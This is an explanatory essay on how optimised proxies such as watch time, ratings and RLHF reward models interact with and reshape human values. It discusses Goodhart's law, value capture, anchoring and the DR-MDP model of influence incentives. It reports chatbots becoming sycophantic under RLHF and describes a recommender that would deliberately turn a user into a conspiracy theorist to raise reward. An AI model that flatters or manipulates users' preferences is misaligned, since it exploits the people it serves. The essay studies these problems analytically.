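# How optimised proxies and human values change each other

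## What is the feedback loop between a proxy and the values behind it?

A video feed that ranks clips by how long people will probably watch them is optimising a proxy. The company may want viewers to find their time well spent, but it has no direct record of that, so it uses minutes watched instead. Viewers respond to the ranking, and their responses become the data for the next ranking. If the ranking also changes what viewers enjoy, the proxy has helped to change what it was meant to approximate. The same loop can form around chatbots trained on users' approval, and around schools and police forces that work to numerical targets.

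One turn of the loop might begin with a viewer who likes cooking videos and is mildly curious about restaurant feuds. One evening her feed offers both, and she watches a feud clip to the end but abandons a recipe halfway. The service logs her watch time, and overnight the company updates its prediction model on her log and everyone else's. The model now predicts that she will spend longer on feud clips, so the next day's feed contains more of them. After some weeks she knows the people involved, has opinions about them, and finds recipes slow. Her clicks reflect this new taste, and the next update uses them. Nobody at the company has to intend this shift for it to happen. She could just as easily have tired of feuds by the second week, and how often real feeds shift tastes is an empirical question.

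An optimiser is any process that selects actions or outputs because they score well on an objective. The ranking algorithm and the firm that tunes it are both optimisers. The algorithm's proxy objective is minutes watched. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of something valued but hard to measure. Minutes, clicks, likes and replies together make up engagement, the recorded use of a service.

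A viewer's preference is her ranking of options at a given time, whether she shows it by choosing or states it when asked. A value is a more lasting standard by which she judges what matters, including which of her own preferences to endorse. She can prefer the feud clip at eleven at night and still hold that an evening should leave her rested. A meta-preference is a preference about her own preferences or about how others may change them. She may wish she wanted feud clips less, or she may be content with the taste but object to a company having cultivated it. The log records her choices, which are evidence of her preferences at the moment of choosing, but it does not record her values or meta-preferences.

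### How the systems work

A recommender system picks a few items for each person from a catalogue too large to browse. Large services commonly do this in two stages. A fast filter cuts the catalogue to a few hundred candidates, using the person's history and the histories of people who behaved similarly. A slower model then predicts how likely the person is to click on each candidate and how long they would stay, and the service combines these predictions into a score and displays the highest-scoring items. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit its predictions to logged behaviour, and the log covers only items that earlier versions of the system displayed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, call content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of harm from a gap between what designers can specify and what they want.

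Reinforcement learning trains a system to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The state then changes, partly because of the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually written $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a video feed, the state could be the viewer's recent history, the action could be the next clip, and the reward could be the minutes she watches. A policy trained on long-run reward can be rewarded for the effect of today's clip on next month's viewing, while a model trained only to predict the next click is not.

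Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) extends the method to language models, where no ready-made reward exists. Developers take a model that can already continue text and sample several answers to the same prompt. People mark which answer they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score $r$, commonly under the assumption that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The score is a proxy for people's approval, which is itself a proxy for the answer being true or useful. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth attributes sycophantic and deceptive chatbots to this arrangement, since users like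 what such models produce.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The worry about targets is much older than these systems. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes this original form of Goodhart's law from the looser uses that followed. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is much broader.

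Monetary policy shows what Goodhart meant. A central bank notices a steady relation between some measure of the money supply and the wider economy, and starts using that measure to guide policy. People then behave differently towards the money it measures. A Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, describes Andersen's 1985 comparison of a range of developed economies. In each country, the measure of money that the authorities targeted had a different relationship to the economy from the measures they did not target.

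Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, arguably came earlier. The more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the social process it was supposed to monitor. Campbell's examples included a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to particular test items, which made the scores useless as information about learning and also made the teaching worse.

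Campbell's law is closer to the feedback loop than Goodhart's because of that second kind of damage, in which the target changes the activity itself. Neither law, as stated, covers changes in what the participants want. A contractor who teaches to the test may still know what a good lesson would be. If he comes to believe that a good lesson is one that raises the score, he has undergone what C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, in which a simplified, usually numerical version of a value takes over a person's practical reasoning.

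### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Neither law specifies when optimising a proxy does harm, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a model to find out. In the model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ features, each with a lowest possible level. True utility increases with every feature, while the proxy increases with only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. A cost function, which also increases with every feature, limits which states are feasible, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The optimiser moves through feasible states, pushing proxy utility towards its maximum.

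Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without lowering the proxy. Using those resources to increase an included feature would raise the proxy, so the proxy would not yet have been at its maximum and the process would not have settled.

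Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender with four features: advertising revenue (from watch time or clicks), engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a crude way of representing finite attention and screen space. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with some effort, so they optimise those two. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The highest feasible true utility is 20, with all four features at 5. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, the proxy is highest when both are zero and revenue and quality are about 7.07 each, which gives a true utility of about 14.1.

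Watch time does not fit this model perfectly, because viewers hardly value minutes in themselves, though minutes correlate with enjoyment. Neth points out that the theorem still applies, since its proof requires only that the proxy increase as its own features increase. The correlation can hold in ordinary conditions and disappear once an optimiser moves resources from enjoyment to minutes.

### When true utility actually falls

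Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a state with a missing feature at its minimum may not even be suboptimal. They therefore add a second theorem, which rests on a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. This condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can drive true utility below any given level, provided that a missing feature can fall low enough.

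Neth objects to both the proviso and the condition, and a small example illustrates most of his argument. Suppose there are two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can be negative. True utility is $x + y$, and the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone.

The starting point, (3, 3), is worth 6. Maximising $x$ drives $y$ to zero, which leaves $2^x \le 19$, so $x \approx 4.25$ and the end state is worth 4.25. The value can rise before it falls. The constraint has slack at (3, 3), and an optimiser that uses it up first reaches about (3.58, 3), worth 6.58. After that, each gain in $x$ requires a lower $y$. At (4, 2) the total is back to 6, and every further step leaves the world worse than it was at the start. Neth mentions that Gao and colleagues found curves of a similar shape in 2023 when they optimised against a simplified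 reward model.

If the optimiser starts at (2, 2) instead, it finishes in the same corner, but this time the value rises, from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the optimiser does harm or good. Here the floor under $y$ stops the damage before it outweighs the gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do state that the floor must be low, so the flaw is less in their theorem than in their summary of it, where they claim arbitrarily large losses from any starting state.

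Compactness is also too strong a condition. It fails for every utility function that has a lower limit, because every affordable state meets any threshold set below that limit, and the affordable states extend downwards without end once the floors are set aside. Neth replaces $x + y$ with $1/(1+e^{-(x+y)})$, which keeps utility between 0 and 1 and ranks all states as before. The best state is still about (3.32, 3.32), and the proxy still leads to the corner, even though compactness no longer holds. Whether compactness holds therefore depends on whether things can get infinitely bad, which is separate from the harm in question.

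Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some missing feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today.

Minimal Balance guarantees that the proxy's end state is worse than the best state. In the example, the best state is worth 6.64 and the end state is worth about 2.4 less. Actual Balance is stricter and guarantees a loss compared with doing nothing. It holds when starting from (3, 3), where the loss is 1.75, but fails from (2, 2), where the result is a gain of 0.25. The squeezed scale affects neither condition, because both depend only on how states rank, not on how far apart they are.

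Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove. If optimising a proxy drives the features it omits to their minimum, and any world with such a feature at its minimum is worse than the present one, it follows almost immediately that the optimisation makes things worse. Actual Balance is still useful because people can argue about it case by case. For the video feed, they can ask whether any amount of watch time could make up for community well-being at its minimum. Most people would probably say no. The answer is less obvious for diversity of content.

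These results concern the end of the process, and Neth says the theorems give no rate at which a proxy goes bad. Other work examines the effect of optimising harder. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares the distribution of the true goal with the distribution of the proxy's error. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, candidates with very high proxy scores tend to be good, and optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the highest scores increasingly come from error, and further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. It also shows that, however little information they supply, some proxy would improve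 on the present if the agent's capabilities were constrained enough.

### When the values move too

Every result so far measures the outcome against a fixed goal. In Neth's example, a unit of beauty is worth as much as a unit of happiness throughout the optimisation. In the opening case, however, the viewer's tastes changed along with the feed.

A small extension of the example, which is not in Neth's paper, lets the person's values change. Give $x$ a weight $w$ and $y$ a weight $2 - w$, so that true utility is $wx + (2-w)y$. The original case is $w = 1$. Suppose living in a world with ever more $x$ and ever less $y$ gradually raises $w$. The start at (3, 3) is worth 6 whatever the weight, and the end state is worth $4.25w$. Once $w$ exceeds about 1.41, the person looks back on the same change as a gain.

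| Weight $w$ on $x$ | Start, (3, 3) | End, (4.25, 0) | Best feasible state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 5.10 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 6.37 | 7.02 |
| 1.9 | 6 | 8.07 | 8.07 |

The numbers can be compared only within a row, because each row uses a different person's scale, or the same person's scale at a different time. At $w = 1.5$ she is glad of the change, though she can still see that a mixed world would have been better. At $w = 1.9$ she no longer thinks so, because the corner is now the best state on her scale. In Neth's terms, Actual Balance fails once $w$ reaches about 1.41, and Minimal Balance fails at 1.9. The proxy was a poor guide to her values when the optimiser started, and it became a good one only because her values moved towards it.

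An analyst who holds values fixed can compute any row of the table correctly. The optimiser did harm according to the weights from before the change, but with the weights from after it, a satisfaction survey would come back positive and the company could reasonably report that its metric tracks what users want. Neither calculation includes the process that raised $w$ from 1 to 1.5, and if the optimiser caused that shift, the shift is part of its effect on the person. This omission is the main reason to analyse values and optimisers together. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the shift was bad. People come to love things they were once indifferent to, sometimes for good reasons, and a higher $w$ looks the same in the formula whether she learned to appreciate $x$ or merely forgot what $y$ was like.

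## How does being measured and rewarded change what a person wants?

In the example of happiness and beauty, the weight $w$ rose without explanation. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have described several processes that could raise it. Some studies of these processes record behaviour, such as how soon people post again after a burst of likes. Others record stated preferences, such as how many stars people give a film. Very few measure values, because researchers can only infer them from what a person will give up for them and how she judges her own wants on reflection.

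### Law school rankings and value capture

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, takes his main case from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of the *US News and World Report* law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. American law schools had no rankings before the magazine published them. Schools might have different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving the local community, so applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education to choose a school. Espeland and Sauder read online discussions between prospective students and found that the rankings had come to dominate most students' choices. A school's rank depends mainly on its incoming students' grades and admission-test scores and on how many of its graduates find jobs. Schools that put their effort into anything else fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants,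 and most schools eventually gave up their separate missions.

Incentives can explain what the schools did without any change in values. An administrator who still cares about the local community has to pursue a higher ranking or lose the money. Some students were also only responding to incentives, since employers look at rankings. But Espeland and Sauder concluded that most students cared about rank directly. These students assumed that the aim was to get into the best school and that the ranking determined which school was best.

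This is limited evidence about values. It depends on how two researchers interpreted what people wrote online, and people who discuss law schools online may care more about rank than people who don't. It also compares different people, those who applied before the rankings existed and those who applied after, so it doesn't show that any one person's values changed. The later applicants may have formed different values from the start.

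Nguyen defines value capture as a process that happens to an agent whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings present an explicit expression of some value, usually simplified or numerical, and she comes to reason mainly in terms of that expression, unmodified, in the relevant domain. The agent can also be a group, such as a government. When the United Nations began to publish its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, the committee behind it said in a long accompanying report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to climb the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on their position.

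Because the expression must be unmodified, many values that people learn from others don't count as value capture. A friend taught Nguyen to hear what is thrilling in live jazz improvisation, and he went on to develop tastes of his own. He got the value from someone else, as people get most of their values, but he adapted it. The definition also doesn't require force or deceit. Someone who buys a step counter because she wants it to motivate her can undergo value capture with full consent.

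### Using a number without being captured by it

Nguyen imagines buying a Fitbit to count his steps because he wants to feel better in his body and the step count gives him a definite target. After a few months, he asks whether chasing steps has made him happier or less stiff. If it hasn't, he drops the target or adds others. This is controlled use of a proxy, because he still judges the proxy by his fuller idea of health. An applicant who wants to become an immigration activist can use law school rankings this way too. She knows that a prestigious degree would give her influence, but she accepts a somewhat less prestigious school because it teaches activist work.

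In other cases, a person still describes her values as she did before but applies them differently. An academic may say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, but gradually come to judge articles by their citations and the journal's status, and start writing articles that do well on those measures. Nguyen calls this application capture and suspects that it is as common as wholesale replacement. A survey of her stated values would not detect the change. An observer would have to see whether she ever checks the measures against the purpose they were supposed to serve, and whether she would give them up if they failed.

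Controlled use can also turn into capture. Nguyen has heard many people say they started wearing a Fitbit for health or happiness and noticed years later that they had forgotten that larger goal. By then, they may no longer care about the things a step count leaves out.

### Why the number wins

A relative of Nguyen's went on a European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goal. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but steps were the only one of the three with a running total.

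Part of a metric's advantage in private reasoning may come from cognitive fluency, which is how easily people take something in. People are more inclined to believe a claim if it is familiar or printed in a more legible font, though neither affects whether it is true. Everyone is familiar with numbers, so a school's rank may convince an applicant more than her vague sense that the school would suit her. The fluency experiments concern belief, and Nguyen himself suggests extending their findings to values. He adds that clear goals are pleasant. Players in a game know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing, and a person who adopts a metric as her goal gets some of the same relief in ordinary life.

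Numbers are useful in public justification for a different reason, which is that people with little shared background can all use them. Nguyen takes this point from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land needed to support a family, so it was smaller where the soil was rich, and judging one took local knowledge. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can record, compare and add up acres without knowing the soil, and large institutions prefer measures of this kind. Similarly, the members of a university department may agree that they care most about curiosity, but whoever cites the student evaluation scores has a case that everyone follows at once, and nobody can argue for curiosity as quickly.

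An institution can't let each person adjust its measure, because the figures would then stop being comparable. A Fitbit's wearer, for example, can't change how it counts steps. Nguyen therefore describes value capture as outsourcing. A person lets an institution decide what exactly fitness or a good education means for her, and the answer she gets is one that suits the institution's record-keeping. She no longer works out her own answer through trial and adjustment. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began looking for elegant climbs instead, and trying to do them with as much control as he could, and his climbing trips then left him restored. If he had also used the scale to judge whether climbing was going well, his misery would have given him no reason to change the goal.

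It is less clear that value capture is a loss of autonomy. In a preprint of the article, Nguyen said that continuing to deliberate over one's values is a central component of autonomy. In the published version he is undecided about the autonomy argument, because people often choose capture knowingly and everyone's values come partly from others. He rests his case on consequences instead, arguing that values people have adjusted themselves tend to suit their lives better because they know their own circumstances better than a distant institution does.

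### Surrogation in the laboratory

Accounting researchers have run experiments on surrogation, a close relative of value capture. For example, a manager whose task is to improve customer satisfaction begins to act as though the survey score were satisfaction itself. In *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments on managers' pay and found that managers tend to use a measure as a surrogate for the strategy behind it, especially when their pay depends on that measure. Paying them on several measures of the same strategy weakened the tendency. Surrogation persisted when the experimenters removed the incentive, and even when they changed it so that maximising the measure meant forgoing a gain.

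The same three researchers reported in 2013 that managers surrogate less when they help select the strategy, but only taking part in the deliberation doesn't seem to have this effect. In 2021, Black, Meservy, Tayler and Williams found that managers surrogated even when they saw a measure but weren't paid based on it.

The managers in these experiments were doing more than chasing a bonus, since their behaviour stayed changed without it. This resembles Nguyen's application capture, because their criterion of success changed while the official aim stayed the same. But the aim belonged to the company, and people may give up an employer's strategy much more easily than something they care about themselves. The experiments can't show how much more easily.

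### The case for metrics

People often do better with a number than without one, and Nguyen accepts much of this objection. *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his 2026 book of the same name, recounts his example of policing in New York. He says he learned it from the television drama *The Wire*. When the city began to publish arrests and closed cases, the figures exposed corruption and bias and helped to reduce them. Later, officers learned to discourage people from reporting crimes and to write speeding tickets, each of which opens a case and closes it immediately. Shared numbers also help very large groups work together on projects such as cutting emissions or raising vaccination rates.

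In *Value Capture*, Nguyen proposes what he calls value federalism, the idea that some values are best set for everyone, as some laws are best set nationally, while others are best left to a community or an individual. A single precise target may be worth its drawbacks in climate policy, but it is hard to see what a society would gain from one for musical taste or family life.

Federalism is a better reply to the point about coordination than to the point about self-correction. Someone with high blood pressure usually feels well, so the feelings Nguyen relies on for adjusting one's values would give him no reason to change anything, while a reading from a monitor would. Nguyen can reply that consulting a reading isn't capture, because the reading informs a concern for health the person already has. This reply is weaker for someone who is trying to stop drinking and keeps a count of sober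 days. The count helps him because he has stopped asking whether it serves his wider values. If he asked every evening, and could discard the count whenever it seemed not to serve them, he would sooner or later find a reason to discard it.

Nguyen grants that people sometimes choose value capture to overcome weakness of will, and that it is sometimes worth the drawbacks. So the disagreement is about how often a person's own reactions are a better guide than the number. They probably are for most hobbies, but probably not for blood pressure or drinking.

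### Ratings that follow the prediction

A number can affect what people report without becoming anyone's goal. Many services display a predicted rating beside each film or product, such as 4.5 stars. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013) describes three controlled laboratory experiments that tested whether such predictions influence people's preferences at the time of consumption. In two of them, participants rated television programmes straight after watching them, and seeing a prediction moved their ratings towards it. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to a number the person has just seen.

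The experiments therefore show a change in stated preference. The viewers may have enjoyed a programme more because they expected to, or they may have enjoyed it no more and picked a number nearer to the one on the screen. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran further randomised experiments that varied how the prediction was displayed. Graphical displays produced less bias than numerical ones, but no display removed it. Part of the effect, though not all, came from the match between the scale of the prediction and the scale of the answer, which suggests that people were partly copying a number. *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*, by the same group, also cites earlier research in which recommendations affected consumers' economic behaviour as well as their ratings, which suggests that anchoring affects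 more than how people fill in a form.

Either way, the rating enters the data from which the service learns. Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, but she sees a prediction of 4.5 and moves a third of the way towards it. She gives the film 3.5. The service now has a record of a preference that is half a star too high. It also underestimates its own mistake, because the prediction was wrong by 1.5 stars and the log shows an error of only 1. An engineer who tested the model on these ratings would find it more accurate than it is, and a model trained on them would learn partly from its own earlier output. (The figure of a third is invented for the illustration.)

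The problem is hard to detect from the log alone. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposes standard documentation for systems that learn from feedback, includes a worked example on the film recommendation site MovieLens. It lists anchoring on the displayed prediction as a possible bias in the site's ratings, and notes that each timestamp records when a user entered the rating, not when she watched the film, which limits what the site can learn about the effects of its own recommendations. Ratings have other sources of error too. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) notes that the same person rates the same item differently on different occasions, and that people mostly rate what they chose to watch, which is mostly what they expected to like.

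Other people's ratings can have a similar effect. *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems* (2024) models users who see a product's past ratings before adding their own. If users ignore the past ratings, the average comes to reflect the product's quality. If every user copies them, a product that starts with one star keeps getting one star however good it is. Real users fall somewhere between these extremes.

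### Likes, habits and outrage

Likes measure how a post is received, and they also reward posting. If people learn from likes as animals learn from food, they should post sooner when likes are plentiful, because they miss more reward with every hour they wait. Posting also takes effort, especially in quick succession. In a simple version of this trade-off, waiting a time $\tau$ between posts requires effort $C/\tau$ and means missing a reward of $\bar{R}\tau$, where $C$ is a constant and $\bar{R}$ is the average rate of reward. The sum is smallest at $\tau = \sqrt{C/\bar{R}}$, so a 1% rise in the reward rate should shorten the wait by about half a per cent.

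Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, fitted a learning model built on this trade-off to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half of these people used Instagram, and the rest used forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes had no effect. The users waited about 18% less between posts, or roughly eight hours, when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was 8% to 18%. When the reward rate was 1% higher, waiting time was 0.34% shorter on Instagram and 0.18% to 0.41% shorter on the forums, a little less than the simple formula gives.

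Such a correlation could have other causes. Someone on holiday, for example, takes better pictures, gets more likes and posts more often. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, and the order varied between participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they got fewer likes. The experiment shows that likes can affect when people post during a short session in an artificial setting. Neither the experiment nor the observational data shows that anyone came to want likes more than before.

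Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, compared how well seven models fitted the posts of 2,696 Twitter users, 1,558 of whom were held back for a preregistered replication. The best-fitting models combined learning from likes with habit, defined as keeping to one's recent pace of posting whatever reward it brings. These models also fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. People still learned from likes, posting sooner after a post that did better than expected. But the most frequent posters showed the strongest signs of habit, and habits can persist even when they conflict with a person's goals. A company that treats frequent posting as a sign of strong desire will therefore make its largest mistakes about its heaviest users. Turner and colleagues found no relation between their model's parameters and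 users' well-being.

*Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* reports that adolescents on Instagram posted less often than adults but adjusted faster to changes in likes. In an experiment with a feed of memes, a drop in likes also lowered adolescents' mood more than adults', and mood is closer to wanting than the timing of posts is. The popular comparison of social media to slot machines goes further than the evidence. Slot machines pay out after an unpredictable number of plays, which psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, there is no direct evidence that recommendation algorithms use such a schedule, although social feedback online is irregular.

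People could also learn what to post from the likes they receive. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an analysis of Twitter debates by Brady and colleagues, in which each additional word that was both moral and emotional raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. If people repeat what earns a reward, they should use more of this language over time. In a 2021 study of Twitter, Brady and colleagues reported that users who received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later.

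This change in behaviour affects everyone who reads the posts, but it doesn't show that the writers became angrier. A user can learn that indignation gets a response and write accordingly, much as the law school administrators learned to work on their rank. She may also come to feel the indignation she has practised expressing, but testing that would require asking her about her feelings over time. Experiments that alter people's whole feeds come closer to doing this than counts of outraged posts do.

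### Choosing and getting used to things

Choosing may itself change how much a person likes the options. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate the items again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists first explained this by proposing that people were reducing the discomfort of having given something up, or that they were inferring their tastes from their own actions. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review the later research and conclude that learning and inference also contribute, and that the change occurs most often when a person's initial preferences are weak or uncertain.

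Studies measure this effect as a change in stated preference, but some of that change may be measurement error. For example, someone might like one mug at 6 out of 10 and another at 5, but rate them hastily and give both 5.5. She picks the first mug, then rates both more carefully and gives them 6 and 5. Her ratings have moved apart, although her preference hasn't changed. People give noisier ratings when they are unsure what they prefer, so this error is largest where the real effect is supposed to be largest. Researchers can control for it by having some people rate the items twice before they choose. If the gap appears in the second rating, the choice didn't cause it. Kanwal and Tran also cite brain-imaging studies that found lasting changes in how the brain represents an option's value after a difficult choice, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

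Repeated contact alone can make people like something more, even if they didn't choose it. This is called the exposure effect, and a recommender that shows mostly one genre could produce it. *SimUSER* (2025) simulated this with 50 artificial users, each driven by a language model, and a recommender that offered only action and horror films. After more than about 20 pages of recommendations, the simulated users tended to rate films in those genres higher and films in very different genres lower. Language models are trained on many descriptions of how people behave, so they could reproduce the exposure effect even if it is weak or absent among real viewers of a feed. The simulation shows what the effect would look like in a service's data, but it is very weak evidence about people.

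If weak preferences do move most, a recommender could much more easily influence how the viewer from the opening case feels about restaurant feuds, which she was only mildly curious about, than put her off cooking, which she already liked. Its choices would generally matter most for new users and unfamiliar subjects, where it also has the least evidence about what the person wanted before it began making recommendations.

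## Why would an optimiser change people's preferences instead of serving them?

A service rewarded for satisfying its users can get more reward by finding things that suit them better, but also if their preferences shift towards what it already has. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system built simply to satisfy people's future preferences will push those preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. For example, if the service has thousands of clips of restaurant feuds and few good recipes, the viewer with a mild interest in feuds might watch for longer once she loves them.

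Russell's argument explains why changing her taste would be profitable, but not how a ranking algorithm with no concept of taste would come to change it.

### Side effects, selection and planning

A feed can change someone's taste even when its training doesn't reward the change. In the opening case, the viewer's new taste was a side effect, because the company ranked clips by how long she would probably watch them, and nothing in the training depended on what she did the next month. If the same clips had made her sick of feuds, the algorithm would still have shown them at first.

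Now suppose the company tries ten versions of its ranking model on separate groups of users for three months and keeps the version with the most watch time. One version happens to show feud clips early on, and its users acquire a taste for them and watch more than any other group, so the company keeps that version. It has chosen a model that changes users' tastes, although its engineers only compared total watch time and may never have thought about taste.

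To plan, a system must also be able to predict how viewers' tastes respond to clips. It could then search for the sequence of clips with the highest predicted total watch time. It might show a viewer a feud clip that she will abandon tonight, because it predicts that the clip will change her tastes and increase her total watch time over the next few months.

Side effects and selection can both change viewers' preferences without the engineers or the machine intending it. A side effect can lower watch time as easily as raise it, but selection keeps the changes that raise it. If a company built a system with no model of how viewers change, the system could not plan to change them, but selection would still act on any differences between versions of the system.

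### A model in which the person can change

In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, one reward function scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, let the reward function change along with the person. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

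$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of possible world states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions open to the system, and $\Theta$ the set of cognitive states the person can be in. The reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ gives the value that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ puts on action $a$ moving the world from $s$ to $s'$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the person's next cognitive state, so a single action can change both.

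A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how a person evaluates what happens, because the available methods for learning reward functions from behaviour can't separate these cleanly. A reader who stops clicking because she no longer trusts the headlines has moved to a new $\theta$, even if she still wants the same things from the news.

These five parts don't determine what the system should maximise, since the person may score the same step differently in different cognitive states. One option is to let the person score each step as they are at that step. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting total real-time reward:

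$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$H$ is the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose reward counts. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time she clicks. The paper compares this objective with seven other possible ones.

To say that a system influenced someone, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction baseline. They imagine a policy $\pi_{noop}$ that does nothing at every step, and look at the probabilities of the different paths that the person's cognitive state could then take. Writing $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for such a path, a policy $\pi$ influences the person if

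$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{noop})$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every policy that is optimal under it. Someone who tires of cooking videos at the same rate as she would have without the system has not been influenced in this sense. If at least one optimal policy lets her preferences develop naturally, the objective creates no influence incentive, although training might still produce a different optimal policy that does influence her.

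This definition deliberately includes side effects. If an objective rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible, the best policy is to act at random. If those random actions happen to shift people's preferences, the objective has an influence incentive, even though the shift adds nothing to the score. An earlier definition by Everitt and colleagues, which uses diagrams of cause and effect, would exclude this case because it counts only cases where control over the person could itself change the score. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because they don't think designers can assume that accidental influence is harmless. The drawback is that "incentive" no longer has its ordinary meaning. A designer who finds an influence incentive can conclude that successful optimisation will change people, but not that the optimiser gains from changing them.

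The baseline is harder to specify in practice than in theory, because a feed has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If the baseline were a feed full of clickbait, switching to ordinary news would count as influence.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has one user, Bob, and two cognitive states, natural and influenced. At each step, the AI either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them puts him in the influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to the natural one.

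In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. In his influenced state, he values being left alone at −100 and being shown conspiracy theories at 100. He starts in his natural state, so he values being shown the first conspiracy theory at −100. By the second, he is in his influenced state, and he values being shown that one and each later one at 100.

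| Number of steps | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Under real-time reward, the best policy is to leave Bob alone if the horizon is one or two steps, and to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way if it is longer. Bob initially objects to this second plan as strongly as the scale allows, but his original preferences determine the reward for only one step. After that, the reward depends on his changed preferences.

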